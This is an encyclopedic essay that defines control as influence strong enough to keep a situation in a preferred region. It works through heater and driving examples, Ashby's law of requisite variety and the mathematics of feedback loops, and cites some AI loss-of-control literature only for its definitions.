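# Control and influence: control as influence strong enough to keep a situation in a preferred region

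## What influence is, and what a preferred region is

An agent, which may be a person, an organisation or a device, influences a situation by making some difference to it. Control is harder to define, and its definition varies among writers in philosophy, engineering, psychology and military affairs. Under one definition, an agent controls a situation when its influence is strong enough to keep the situation within a range of conditions that the agent prefers.

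When a passenger remarks that the ring road is usually quicker at this hour and the driver takes it, the passenger has influenced the journey without controlling the car. Turchin (1991), in *Control in Terms of Statements and Commands*, uses driving as an example of control in cybernetics, the study of communication and control in machines and living things. The driver watches and listens to the surroundings and varies the position of the wheels to keep the car on the road. If the wind pushes the car to the left, the driver steers to the right, while the passenger's remark does nothing to correct for the wind.

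### Influence as a difference

This notion of influence comes from the philosophy of causation. Counterfactual theories, which became popular after David Lewis published his in 1973, explain causal claims in terms of what would have happened if things had gone differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the basic form: "If event c had not occurred, event e would not have occurred". If the passenger had stayed silent, the driver would have taken the old road.

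Philosophers have found many difficulties in turning that conditional into a full theory of causation. Suppose, for example, that the radio was about to give the same advice. The driver would then have taken the ring road anyway, so the passenger's remark made no difference to the route, even though it persuaded the driver. This is a serious problem for a theory of causation. It is a smaller one here, because comparing influence with control depends on how much an agent's conduct changes the situation, and the remark did not change the route.

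The definition should also cover chance. In *Causation As Influence* (2000), Lewis considered only deterministic laws, but granted that causation in the actual world probably requires a probabilistic analysis. So an agent influences a situation if, had the agent acted otherwise, the situation or the chance of some outcome would be different. A remark that raises the chance that the driver takes the ring road from 50 to 51 per cent is influence, even if on most days the driver would have taken the same road without it.

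Influence in this sense can be very small. On the day of the 2012 US presidential election, Facebook showed most of its adult American users reminders to vote and withheld them from a small group chosen at random. In *Social influence and political mobilization*, Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) matched about 15 million of these users to public voting records. Turnout was 74.08 per cent among those assigned to both kinds of reminder and 73.91 per cent among those assigned to neither. After adjustment for users' behaviour in the 2010 election, the estimated effect was 0.24 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.44. Jones, Bond and colleagues calculated from this that the reminders directly brought out about 90,000 extra voters. On this evidence the influence is probably real, though the lower end of the interval is close to zero. But turnout would have been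 about 74 per cent with or without the reminders, and it is impossible to tell from a single voter's record whether that voter was one of the 90,000.

An effect that nobody wants also counts as influence. In *The effects of intranasal esketamine (84 mg) and oral mirtazapine (30 mg)* (van de Loo, Bervoets and colleagues, 2017), 24 healthy volunteers drove 100 kilometres on a Dutch highway eight hours after taking a drug or a placebo. They were told to hold a steady, straight course in their lane at 95 kilometres an hour. A computer recorded how much the car weaved, measured as the standard deviation of its position (roughly, its typical distance from its own average line). The mean was 17.25 centimetres after the placebo and 19.38 after mirtazapine, an antidepressant. The difference of 2.13 centimetres is slightly below the 2.4 that researchers usually take as the mark of clinically relevant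 impairment, which corresponds to a blood alcohol level of 0.05 per cent. The mirtazapine influenced the car's path against the driver's efforts, but it would be odd to say that it controlled the car.

Almost anything near a situation influences it in this sense, including the weather and the other traffic, so control has to mean more than influence. Defining it requires a few more terms.

### The terms that control needs

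A *state* is a description of everything that matters about a situation at one moment. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) defines it more broadly as "the condition of the universe", but nobody could write that down. For lane-keeping, the car's distance from the middle of the lane, its heading and its speed are enough. The colour of the seats doesn't matter, but the fuel level would if running out were a concern.

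The *preferred region* is the set of states that the controller, or whoever it acts for, wants the situation to stay in. A chauffeur, for example, keeps to the speed that the employer likes. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is in a lane 3.5 metres wide. The car is inside its lane as long as its centre is within 85 centimetres of the lane's centre, and the region is the set of all states that meet this condition. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines a goal as a desired state of the world or a non-empty set of such states.

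A *disturbance* is anything other than the controller that would move the situation, such as a gust, a rut in the road, or a passenger who grabs the wheel. The passenger is also exerting influence, so one agent's influence can be another's disturbance. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Control*, an article in an online encyclopaedia of cybernetics, uses the term "uncontrollable disturbances", which fits the driver's position well enough, since the driver cannot stop the wind and can only offset its effect on the car. A controller may not need to know what the disturbance is. Marken, in *The Study of Living Control Systems*, describes organisms as acting to achieve intended results despite disturbances that are unpredictable and often undetectable. A driver who sees the car drift can correct it without knowing whether the wind or the slope of the road is causing it.

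The *baseline* is what would happen if the supposed controller did nothing. If a driver lets go of the wheel, for example, the car soon leaves its lane. The baseline matters because people often get what they want without doing anything for it. Chin and colleagues give the example of a goal that the sun rise each day. Humanity reliably achieves this goal but does not control the sunrise, because it is a "foregone conclusion". The baseline usually includes other influences. The Facebook users who saw no reminder still lived through an election on which campaigns spent about 7 billion dollars, so the comparison measures only what the reminders added. "Doing nothing" sometimes has to be specified too, since a driver who lets go of the wheel at 95 kilometres an hour and a driver who never left home have both, in a sense, done nothing.

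A *policy* is a rule for what the controller does in each circumstance it may meet, such as "the further the car drifts to one side, the more I steer to the other". A single act can have influence, but keeping a car in its lane for an hour takes more than one, because even a well-judged turn of the wheel corrects for only one gust of wind. A policy can be built into a device rather than held in someone's mind, as in a thermostat that switches the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21.

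The last element is the *reliability level*, which is how probable staying in the region must be to count as control. Chin and colleagues leave the standard to the context and to whoever sets the goal, though they rule out success by random chance alone. Their numerical example is equipment with 95 per cent uptime, which must be within its operating conditions 95 per cent of the time. That figure is a share of time, not the probability of never leaving the region. Equipment that meets it may still be out of range for 18 days in a year, and its chance of a year without a lapse may be close to zero. A reliability level therefore needs a stated period. If a car has a 99 per cent chance of staying in its lane for any given hour, and the hours are independent, its chance of staying in its lane for 24 hours is about 79 per cent.

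### Why a region and not a point

The definition uses a preferred region because no real controller holds a situation at a single exact state. The Dutch volunteers on placebo were rested, healthy and told to drive straight, and their cars still wandered with a standard deviation of 17 centimetres. Position varies continuously, so the chance of finding a car exactly on a chosen line at a given instant is zero. If control required an exact position, nobody would be in control of anything. Even "the door is locked", which sounds like a single state, covers many slightly different positions of the bolt.

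Engineered devices are no more exact. The Watt governor, a standard textbook example of a control device, regulates the speed of a steam engine. If the engine drives several looms, for example, adding another would slow it down. A spindle turns with the engine and carries two balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a valve lets in less steam, and when it slows, the arms drop and the valve lets in more. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, shows that the governor keeps the speed within a limited range, rather than constant as writers commonly claim, because the speed still depends weakly on the load. Body temperature and blood pressure also vary within a range, rising and falling with the body's energy needs. Weinberger thinks that even talk of a range puts too much weight on constancy and hides the governor's other job, which is to match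 the supply of steam to the demand. That is a fair warning about how the device works, but the idea of a region can accommodate it, since the speed is free to vary inside the region and some of that variation may be useful.

Specifying a region also lets us say how demanding a task is. In *The contours of control*, Shepherd (2013) imagines a man who throws a dart at a bullseye a hundred times. He hits it 11 times, lands within one inch of it 46 times, and lands within five inches 82 times. If the required reliability is 80 per cent, the same skill is enough for the five-inch region but falls far short for the one-inch region. We can therefore say whether he controls where the dart lands only after specifying the region and the reliability level.

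The same holds for the car. If a driver's average line runs down the middle of the 3.5-metre lane, the car has to drift nearly five standard deviations to cross the edge after the placebo, and more than four after mirtazapine. On these figures the drug measurably influences the car's path, but the driver still keeps the car in the lane nearly all the time. If the region were narrow enough, the same two centimetres would matter a great deal.

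### Four things that people call control

The word "control" has other uses, which are easy to confuse. *A Guide to Constructs of Control* (Skinner, 1996) presents a framework covering more than 100 terms from the psychological literature. One of its basic distinctions is between objective control, subjective control and experiences of control. Four uses are enough here: an ability, the exercise of that ability, the feeling of having it, and formal authority.

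Someone can have the ability to control a situation without exercising it. In the Dutch driving test, a licensed instructor sat in the passenger's seat with a second set of controls. While the drive went well, the instructor could have taken over the car but had no reason to. Shepherd also distinguishes possessing control from exercising it, and adds a case of success with hardly any control of either kind. Frankie, a hopeless batter, shuts his eyes, swings hard and hits the first home run of his life. He got what he intended, but he would nearly always miss if the pitch varied by an inch or a mile an hour.

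People can feel in control of a situation they cannot control. For example, someone may be satisfied by pressing a button that lights up but connects to nothing. In *Perceived Control in Multiple Option Scenarios*, Cramer, Nickels and DeBlock (2023) set out to compare perceived control with actual control. They gave almost 500 undergraduates scenarios with two to five options, where the goal was to end up with a short period of time. In some scenarios all the options stood for the same unknown period, and in others they stood for different ones. When every option leads to the same result, the choice doesn't affect it, however much in control the chooser feels.

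Soldiers and managers often use "control" to mean formal authority. Chin and colleagues cite a military definition of control as a commander's authority over part of the activities of subordinate organisations. A commander whose radio has failed still has that authority but may be unable to direct those organisations. A hijacker can control a plane without any authority to do so. Here, "control" means the ability to keep a situation in a preferred region, and the exercise of that ability. Having control does not depend on feeling in control, and authority matters as one means of getting it.

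### The threshold definition and four other views

Control is influence strong enough to keep a situation in a preferred region, with the required reliability, whatever disturbances act on it. The *threshold* is the least influence that will do this, which gives the "threshold definition" its name. Brcic and Yampolskiy give a similar definition, in which a system A controls another system if it can influence that system "to achieve A's desired subset of state space". A competent driver normally has enough influence to keep the car in its lane, but the passenger who comments on the route does not.

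Four other views compete with this one. The first defines control as feedback, in which the controller chooses its next action by comparing the present state with the wanted one. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Powers' Definition of Control* gives a simple mathematical version, in which action offsets disturbance and keeps what the controller perceives very close to what it wants. The second view comes from control theory, the mathematical study of how inputs steer a system, and defines control as the power to bring the system into any state one chooses. The third, held by Shepherd and, with some differences, by Chin and colleagues, ties control to reliably achieving an aim. The fourth treats control as only a degree of influence, with no threshold between the two. Cramer and colleagues grade actual control by a "make-a-difference metric", and Krippendorff's definition, in a dictionary entry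 on Principia Cybernetica Web, counts any "directing influence on the behavior of a system" as control.

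## The threshold definition and why it asks for more than influence

### Reaching a region and staying in it

In Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey, A controls B if A can influence B to achieve A's desired subset of state space. They kept their definitions informal so that a wide readership could follow them, but this means "achieve" can be read as either reaching that subset or staying in it. Suppose someone lights a stove in a cold cabin and the temperature climbs from 5 °C to 35 °C, spending a few minutes around a comfortable 20 °C on the way. The stove has achieved the preferred region only in the first sense, because the cabin did not stay there.

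In their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy use separate terms for staying in the region. They define robustness as staying within the desired subset of states despite perturbations, and stability as an intrinsic tendency to return to that subset after a perturbation. Neither property requires a controller. If a deep cave stays at 12 °C through summer and winter, its temperature is robust for anyone who wants to store wine there, although nobody controls it.

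The threshold definition combines control and robustness. The situation has to stay in the region despite the disturbances, and it has to stay there because of what the agent does or could do.

### The definition in full

The full definition has several parts:

> A controls S if some policy available to A keeps S in region R over period T, despite disturbances D, with probability at least p, and the baseline does not.

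Here A is the agent and S is the situation. The last clause means that if A did nothing, S would stay in R over T with probability less than p.

Most of these parts appear in an older account of regulation in living things, in Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Ashby considered disturbances that threaten to drive an organism's "essential variables", such as its blood volume, outside their proper range if a regulator does nothing. The regulator succeeds if it matches its responses to the disturbances so that every outcome falls within an acceptable set. That set corresponds to R, and the case where the regulator does nothing corresponds to the baseline. Ashby calls this regulation and uses "control" for the power to choose a target and get it, so the threshold definition is closer to his sense of regulation.

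*Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets* (Gao, Johansson and Xie, 2019) gives a mathematical counterpart to this definition from control engineering, for systems that move in steps and partly at random. A set of states qualifies if, from any starting point inside it, at least one policy keeps the system inside for N steps with probability at least ε. The set corresponds to R, N to T and ε to p. Disturbances are included in the probabilities of moving from one state to another.

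Gao and colleagues find the highest probability that any policy can achieve by working backwards from the last step. For each state, they choose the action that gives the best chance of staying inside the region at every remaining step. This matters when an action that looks good now leaves the system badly placed later, as when someone burns most of the firewood on the first cold night.

The starting point also matters. *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions with Bayesian Inference for Unknown Stochastic Differential Equations* (2023) defines a similar property relative to a starting state, a period and a probability. A driver may be able to keep a car in its lane if it starts near the middle, but not if it is already sliding off the road. Brcic and Yampolskiy use the term "catastrophic outcome" for a state with no way back to the desired subset.

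Gao and colleagues' definition has no baseline clause, so a set that the system would never leave on its own also satisfies it. This is reasonable in their air traffic example, where the aim is for each aircraft to stay in a safe region, but less suitable for deciding whether a particular agent is in control.

### A heated cabin

Suppose that each kilowatt of heating makes a cabin 5 °C warmer than the air outside. The outside temperature is constant during each day and is equally likely to be anywhere from -10 to +10 °C. The owner wants the cabin to be between 18 and 22 °C, the range Chin and colleagues use in their office building example. Without heating, the cabin is the same temperature as the air outside, so it is never in this range.

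A 2 kW heater that the owner can turn up and down will warm the cabin by up to 10 °C. It can raise the temperature from -10 to 0 °C on the coldest day and from 5 to 15 °C on a milder one, so it influences the temperature in all weather. But the cabin can reach 18 °C only when it is at least 8 °C outside, which happens on 10 per cent of days. The table compares this heater with three others.

| Heater | Outside temperatures at which the cabin is at 18 to 22 °C | Share of days |
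|---|---|---|
| 2 kW, adjustable | 8 to 10 °C | 10% |
| 4 kW, adjustable | -2 to 10 °C | 60% |
| 5.6 kW, adjustable | -10 to 10 °C | 100% |
| 5.6 kW, stuck at full power | -10 to -6 °C | 20% |

By the same arithmetic, an adjustable heater needs a maximum power of at least 1.6 + 4p kilowatts to keep the temperature in the preferred region on a given day with probability p. That is 5.2 kW for 90 per cent, 5.4 kW for 95 per cent and 5.6 kW for certainty. An owner who requires 90 per cent and has a 4 kW heater has a great deal of influence over the temperature but does not control it.

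### What the five parameters do

The definition has five parameters: the region, the period, the disturbances, the probability and the set of policies available to the agent. The baseline clause adds a comparison.

Without a region, control can't be distinguished from influence. Suppose the owner of the 2 kW heater cares only about keeping the cabin from falling below freezing. The heater is then strong enough even on the coldest day, whereas an unheated cabin would be below freezing on half of all days. With the same heater, the owner controls whether the cabin falls below freezing but not whether it is comfortable. A region can also include conditions about time. Ashby gives the example of a thermostat that must usually keep the temperature between 36 and 37 °C and, after a displacement of 10 degrees, must bring it back within a minute.

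Without a stated period, a brief visit to the region would count as control. A longer period also raises the threshold. If each day's weather is independent of the day before, the 4 kW heater has only a 2.8 per cent chance of keeping the temperature in the region for a whole week. A 95 per cent chance of a comfortable week requires about 5.57 kW, compared with 5.4 kW for a single day. Over an unlimited period, any fixed daily chance of failure, however small, reduces the chance of unbroken success to zero. Gao and colleagues accordingly find that a set in which a system can stay forever with a given probability always contains a smaller set in which it can stay forever with certainty.

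EA Forum's *Limits to Control*, a topic page about limits to controlling fully autonomous AI, adopts Brcic and Yampolskiy's definition and adds that "long term" means forever in theory and hundreds of years in practice. It also specifies the preferred region as the environmental conditions that humans need to survive. Both choices make the standard much harder to meet than the definition alone suggests.

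A claim of control has to specify the disturbances, because they determine how hard the task is. Otherwise someone could imagine an avalanche that no heater would survive and conclude that nobody controls the temperature of anything, or assume mild weather and conclude the opposite. In a climate where the outside temperature ranges from 8 to 12 °C, the 2 kW heater keeps the temperature in the preferred region every day.

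The likelihood of each disturbance matters as well as the range. Suppose the outside temperatures followed a bell curve around 0 °C with a standard deviation of 5 °C. The 5.6 kW heater would then fail on about 2 per cent of days, and no heater of finite power could be guaranteed to succeed, because a bell curve has no lowest temperature. Engineers often use a stricter concept, the robust controlled invariant set, which is a region where the system can be kept whatever the disturbances, provided they stay within known bounds. Gao and colleagues introduced their probabilistic version partly to handle disturbances without such bounds.

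That is one reason the definition includes a probability. Requiring certainty would rule out control over anything exposed to unbounded disturbances, while requiring only a possibility of success would count the 2 kW heater, which succeeds on one day in ten. How high p should be depends on the purpose, and people in different fields set it very differently.

The set of policies determines what the agent can do, and it may be smaller than the equipment suggests. Chin and colleagues distinguish a system's intrinsic variety, which is what it can do, from its effective variety, which is what it will do. Their example is a heater with enough power for the room but settings that never let it run at its maximum. If a thermostat limited the 5.6 kW heater to 4 kW, the cabin would be comfortable on 60 per cent of days. An owner who can remove that limit still has the full range of policies, even though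 the thermostat does not.

A policy is "open to A" only if A can identify it and carry it out with the information A has. If control required only that a suitable policy exist, a thief would control any combination lock, because some sequence of turns opens it and the thief is physically able to perform that sequence. But a thief who doesn't know the combination can't pick out the right sequence. The mathematical version makes a similar assumption. In the policies that Gao and colleagues consider, each action depends on the current state, so the controller must be able to observe that state.

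The baseline clause excludes outcomes that would happen anyway, such as the sunrise, but its results are less obvious when another agent is already keeping the situation in the preferred region. In the mirtazapine experiment, an instructor sat beside the volunteers as they drove. If the only disturbances are wind and bends in the road, the car would almost certainly stay in its lane even if the instructor did nothing, so the instructor does not control its position under this definition. If the driver might also fall asleep, doing nothing is no longer enough, and an instructor who can take over in time does have control. This seems right, since the instructor's set of controls is there for emergencies.

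### Enough strength, and the ability to vary it

An influence is strong enough for control if it can counteract the disturbances that occur, and a larger influence does not always do this better. In the climate of 8 to 12 °C, a heater that adds at most 10 °C gives its owner control of the cabin's temperature. In the harsher climate, a heater stuck at 5.6 kW adds 28 °C every day, but the cabin is comfortable on only one day in five. A 10 kW heater stuck at full power would be worse, because the cabin would never be cooler than 40 °C.

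Likewise, an influence as small as Facebook's voting reminders could decide whether turnout passed a given level only if turnout would otherwise be within about a quarter of a percentage point of that level.

The stuck heater also shows that the agent must be able to vary the effect. On the coldest day, the cabin needs at least 28 °C of warming to reach 18 °C. On the warmest day, it can take at most 12 °C of warming before it passes 22 °C. The heater must therefore be able to vary its effect by at least 16 °C, from 12 to 28. This figure is the range of the disturbance less the width of the region:

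20 °C - 4 °C = 16 °C

The heater's output must be adjustable from 2.4 to 5.6 kW, a range of 3.2 kW. It doesn't need to go below 2.4 kW, so a heater that cannot be switched off would be suitable if it covered this range. A range of 3.2 kW is not enough by itself, because it must also be in the right place. A heater adjustable from zero to 3.2 kW would keep the cabin comfortable on only 40 per cent of days.

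When the disturbance varies by no more than the width of the region, the correction doesn't need to vary. In the climate of 8 to 12 °C, a 2 kW heater stuck at full power would keep the cabin between 18 and 22 °C every day. Under the threshold definition, an owner who chooses to run it has control, because "leave it on" is a policy and the cabin would be too cold without it. Anyone who defines control as correction by feedback would disagree, since this heater never responds to the temperature.

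### The law of requisite variety

The subtraction works because temperature varies along a single scale. Many disturbances do not. A doctor who faces twelve different infections, for example, cannot subtract one from another. For such cases Ashby instead counts the distinct disturbances and the distinct responses, and calls each count a variety.

He presents regulation as a game between two players. D, the disturbance, chooses a row in a table. R, the regulator, sees the choice and picks a column. The letter where the row and column meet is the outcome.

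| D's move | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

Suppose R wants the outcome a. R can always get it by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. If R could play only β, the outcome would be a, c or b, depending entirely on D. Ashby remarks that if the regulator never varies its move, D has, "as it were", full control over the outcomes. The stuck heater is like this regulator, and the weather is like D. But the weather does not control anything in the sense used here, because it has no preferred region.

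The law of requisite variety gives a lower limit on the number of different outcomes R can leave. It holds if no single response produces the same outcome against two different disturbances. Suppose there are 12 disturbances and 4 responses. R needs a different response for each disturbance it brings to the same outcome, so it can produce any one outcome against at most four disturbances. The 12 disturbances therefore lead to at least 12 ÷ 4 = 3 different outcomes. In general, r disturbances and c responses leave at least r/c outcomes.

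The cabin fits this scheme if we divide the outside temperatures into five bands, each as wide as the preferred region. The coldest band, from -10 to -6 °C, needs 5.6 kW. The next four need 4.8, 4, 3.2 and 2.4 kW. At any one setting, each band produces a different range of inside temperatures, so the condition holds. A single setting can keep the cabin in the preferred region for only one band in five, which is the stuck heater's 20 per cent. With three settings, the maximum is 60 per cent.

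A much harsher climate, ranging from -38 to +10 °C, would give 12 disturbances, each a 4 °C band of outside temperature. A large heater with four settings could at best limit the inside temperature to three such bands. Settings of 3.2, 5.6, 8 and 10.4 kW achieve this, as each covers a 12 °C range of outside temperatures and keeps the cabin between 14 and 26 °C. If all outside temperatures were equally likely, the cabin would be between 18 and 22 °C a third of the time.

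The law is simpler in logarithms. If V_D, V_R and V_O are the logarithms of the number of disturbances, responses and outcomes, then

V_O ≥ V_D - V_R

Variety is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. Twelve disturbances have a variety of 3.58 bits and four responses have 2 bits, which leaves at least 1.58 bits, the logarithm of 3. Ashby sums up the law as "variety can destroy variety".

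Logarithms also make it easy to add up separate means of response. In one of Ashby's exercises, a ship's bridge can signal one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and choose one of fifty rudder positions every second. These amount to 0.63 and 5.64 bits a second, or about 6.3 together. Ashby assumes experience has shown that this is enough for full regulation, so gusts, traffic and shoals do not normally threaten the ship with more than about 6.3 bits of variety a second. We can therefore also use the law to estimate the disturbances from the responses.

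### When fewer responses are enough

When the condition about columns fails, as it often does, a regulator may manage with fewer responses. Ashby gives the example of a butler who expects one of three guests but doesn't know which. Mr. A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs. B only gin or brandy, and Mr. C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar contains whisky, gin and sherry. The butler needs only two of these drinks, gin for Mrs. B and sherry for either Mr. A or Mr. C.

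Ashby extended the law to cover this. If each outcome appears k times in a column instead of once, the minimum falls by the logarithm of k:

V_O ≥ V_D - V_R - log k

A passive barrier has a similar effect when it absorbs part of the disturbance before the regulator has to act. Ashby's examples include a tortoise's shell and a seal's blubber. In the cabin, thick stone walls might keep the temperature without heating between -5 and +5 °C. The range of correction needed would then fall from 16 to 6 °C.

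For this reason, a common version of the law, under which a controller must always have at least as much variety as the disturbances, is too strong. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* rejects this version because it ignores buffering. Its example is a bacterium that looks for food and avoids poisons with only two actions: increasing or decreasing the rate of its random movements. These are normally enough to find a favourable spot in quite a complex environment. The example supports the weaker version of the law, but because the bacterium succeeds only "normally", it also illustrates why a definition of control needs a reliability level.

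### Why enough variety does not guarantee control

The law sets a minimum amount of variety, but a regulator that meets it can still fail. The 2 kW heater could have a dial with a hundred positions, far more than the five settings the cabin needs, and every one would still be too weak on most days. Likewise, a butler with whisky, gin and rum would have three drinks for three guests but could please only Mrs. B.

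The responses also have to match the disturbances. Suppose someone turns the dial of the 5.6 kW heater at random each morning to one of the five useful settings. The right setting comes up one time in five, so the cabin is comfortable on 20 per cent of days, no better than with the heater stuck at full power. Ashby's version of the law for probabilities shows why. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

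H(E) ≥ H(D) + H_D(R) - H(R)

Here H(E) is the uncertainty about the outcome, H(D) about the disturbance, and H(R) about the response. H_D(R) is the uncertainty about the response that remains once we know the disturbance. If the response depends only on the disturbance, H_D(R) is zero and all the variety in the responses can help. If the response is random, H_D(R) equals H(R), the two terms cancel, and the minimum of H(E) is as high as it would be with no regulator.

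A system can also reduce the variety of outcomes without producing the right one. A faulty thermostat that always kept the cabin at 30 °C would remove all the variety, but the owner would still be too hot. Ashby says a thermostat must keep the temperature within close limits, and that those limits must match the desired ones.

*What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) describes the method of counting disturbances as the key assumption for applying the law to the real world. The outside temperature can take infinitely many values, and we counted five only because the preferred region was 4 °C wide. A region 2 °C wide would give ten. The method of counting also affects Ashby's claim, based on the law, that Hitler's power of regulation over Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power". Ashby left this for the future to test. The claim is plausible if regulation means responding to everything that happens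 in a country, but much less plausible if the preferred region is as wide as remaining in office, since most daily events do not threaten a dictator's position and need no response from him.

Counting options also ignores scale. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) calls for a version of the law that accounts for the scale at which disturbances and responses occur. *Special Operations Forces* (2016) similarly argues that the law alone cannot explain how an organism regulates itself, because living things face stresses on several scales at once. An organisation with a thousand ways of handling a customer's complaint may have no way of handling a flood. The number of options an agent has therefore doesn't show whether they keep the situation in the preferred region, as the threshold definition requires.

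The regulator in the game sees each disturbance and responds before the outcome is settled. Brcic and Yampolskiy list the law as proven under perfect information and infinite speed. Real regulators have neither, which can only make the outcome worse than the minimum the law sets. Ashby gives examples of regulators that lack information: a driver behind a rain-covered windscreen, and a railway signalman who knows there is fog but not where the trains are. Chin and colleagues imagine a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year, which would be useless however powerful the heater.

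Speed makes the biggest difference to how a controller can work. A mouse that sees the cat coming can avoid harm entirely by reaching its hole before the cat strikes. In many other cases, the disturbance begins to take effect before the regulator can finish responding, which makes the perfect regulation of Ashby's table impossible.

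## Control as correction by feedback

Theorists who define control as correction by feedback hold that it requires negative feedback, the engineers' term for action that reduces the gap between a sensed value and a wanted one. On this view, the owner of the stuck heater does not control the cabin's temperature, however comfortable the cabin is. They therefore treat control as different in kind from influence, since even a very strong influence is not control if it never corrects anything.

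*Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (Powers, 1978) sets out the mathematics of perceptual control theory, which holds that organisms use behaviour to control what they sense. A driver, for example, steers to keep the view of the road ahead nearly constant. The wanted value is called the *reference value*. The user of an artificial device usually sets it, but in an organism it comes from within. Powers equates the reference value with a purpose. The controlled variable may depend on several physical quantities at once. In Marken's example, Romeo controls his distance from Juliet, which depends on where both of them are.

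### The parts of a controller

A controller of this kind needs five things:

- a variable to control
- a means of sensing that variable
- a reference value for it
- a range of actions that influence it
- a rule that uses the reference value and the sensed value to choose an action that tends to bring them together.

In a heated room, the variable is the air temperature, a thermometer senses it, and the dial sets the reference value. The thermostat's switch applies the rule by turning the boiler on or off.

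An avalanche that destroys a village has an enormous effect on it but has no reference value and senses nothing. If it were going to miss the village, it would not turn. Ice also splits rock without sensing or aiming at anything. Makers of slate tiles traditionally wetted slabs in winter so that the freezing water would split them into thin sheets. The ice split the slate, but only the workers were in control, because they did whatever was necessary to get sheets of the right kind.

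Control also requires more than keeping something in place. In *When causation does not imply correlation*, Kennaway (2013) points out that a nail can stop an object from moving despite the forces on it, yet nobody considers a nail a control system. He reserves the term for systems that draw on a source of energy to actively maintain a variable. A ball in a bowl also tends to return to the bottom, but a steady push holds it to one side for as long as the push lasts.

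### The simple loop

The feedback view can be expressed in two equations. Let p be the sensed value of the variable, r the reference value, d the effect of the disturbance and o the effect of the controller's action. Then

p = o + d

o = K(r - p)

K is the loop gain, which is how strongly the controller responds to each unit of error. If we measure everything from the wanted value, r is 0 and the action is -Kp. Substituting this into the first equation gives p = d - Kp, and therefore

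p = d/(1 + K)

The controller leaves a fraction 1/(1 + K) of the disturbance uncorrected. For a disturbance of 10, the results are:

| Loop gain K | Action o | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | -5 | 5 |
| 9 | -9 | 1 |
| 99 | -9.9 | 0.1 |

If the preferred region is plus or minus 1, the gain K must be at least 9. A controller with a gain of 1 has all five parts and corrects in the right direction, but it leaves the variable far outside the region. The feedback view therefore also has a threshold for control, which is a minimum gain. In general, a region extending w to each side of the reference value requires a gain of at least d/w - 1.

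An article on Principia Cybernetica Web accepts this consequence. Because Powers's scheme is quantitative, it contains no sharp distinctions between cases of control, only larger or smaller values. Even the idea that the controller controls the variable, and not the other way round, depends on the size of the gain. With any reference value, the loop settles at

p = (Kr + d)/(1 + K)

The variable's final value is a weighted average of the reference value and the disturbance. When the gain K is 1, the two count equally, and the variable ends up halfway between them. When K is 99, the reference value counts 99 times as much as the disturbance. In the table, raising the gain from 9 to 99 cuts the error to a tenth of its previous size but increases the action only from 9 to 9.9.

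### How good must the correction be?

Jeff Hunter suggested in a 1992 email discussion that a good control system keeps its error within a specified distance of zero for a specified percentage of the time, given a certain class of disturbances. This standard is very like the threshold definition. His own program, with a loop gain of at most 0.5, kept a variable within 8 units of zero 93 per cent of the time. Powers (1992) replied in *Loose control systems* that this was a meaningless way to evaluate control. A gain of 0.5 leaves two thirds of every disturbance uncorrected, and if that is good enough, "It's just lucky that control this poor suffices." Most of the systems he had measured in people had gains well over 30, and some had gains of 200.

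Powers has a point, because the 93 per cent means little until we know how often the variable would have stayed within 8 units without the controller. The baseline clause requires this comparison. If the disturbances followed a bell curve and the simple loop applied, the figure would be about 77 per cent. But the difference matters to someone who needs 90 per cent reliability, because the weak controller provides it and doing nothing does not. A high gain does not guarantee that the variable stays in the preferred region either. With a gain of 30, a disturbance of 100 leaves an error of more than 3, outside a region of plus or minus 1. Powers's standard is how much of a disturbance the controller removes, while Hunter's is whether the remaining error is small enough.

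The controller also needs enough output. Powers notes that if a disturbance is too large, the output rises to its maximum and control is lost. Suppose the controller with a gain of 99 can produce an action of at most 5. It then leaves an error of 5 against a disturbance of 10, the same error as a controller with a gain of 1.

Delay limits how high the gain can be. Suppose a controller with a gain of 9 meets a disturbance of 10, and each action takes effect only at the next step. It responds to the error of 10 with an action of -90, which takes the variable to -80. It then responds with 720, and the swings keep growing. Powers showed that the loop can settle if the action moves only part of the way to its calculated value at each step. Moving a tenth of the way gives an action of -9 and immediately cuts the error to 1, but moving a fifth of the way makes the variable swing between 10 and -8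 forever.

The correction must oppose the disturbance. If the feedback is positive, the action adds to the disturbance, and Powers calculated that a positive loop gain of 0.9 makes the disturbance's effect ten times as large. Such a system senses, acts and has plenty of influence, but it pushes in the same direction as the disturbance.

### Strong influence without correlation

Controllers that correct well produce misleading data. Kennaway simulated one whose action builds up over time, so that the action changes at a rate of 100 times the current error per second. The variable is the sum of the action and a random disturbance, as in the simple loop, and the reference value stays at zero. The disturbance varies smoothly over about a second, which is slow compared with the controller's response time of about a hundredth of a second. In a run of 1,000 seconds, the correlations were:

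| Pair | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Action and controlled variable | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and controlled variable | 0.043 |
| Action and disturbance | -0.999 |

Kennaway treats correlations smaller than about 0.05 in these runs as indistinguishable from zero. The action and the disturbance are the only things that directly affect the variable, yet neither is correlated with it. They are almost perfectly correlated with each other, even though the controller never senses the disturbance and can respond to it only through its effect on the variable.

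The disturbance shows almost no correlation with the variable because the controller cancels nearly all of its effect. The variable varies only about one twenty-third as much as the disturbance. The action is uncorrelated with the variable because, in this model, the error determines how fast the action changes, not how large it is. An action that wanders between limits passes through each level about as often on the way up as on the way down, so its level is uncorrelated with its rate of change. In the simple loop, by contrast, the action is always -K times the variable when the reference value is zero, so the two have a perfect negative correlation.

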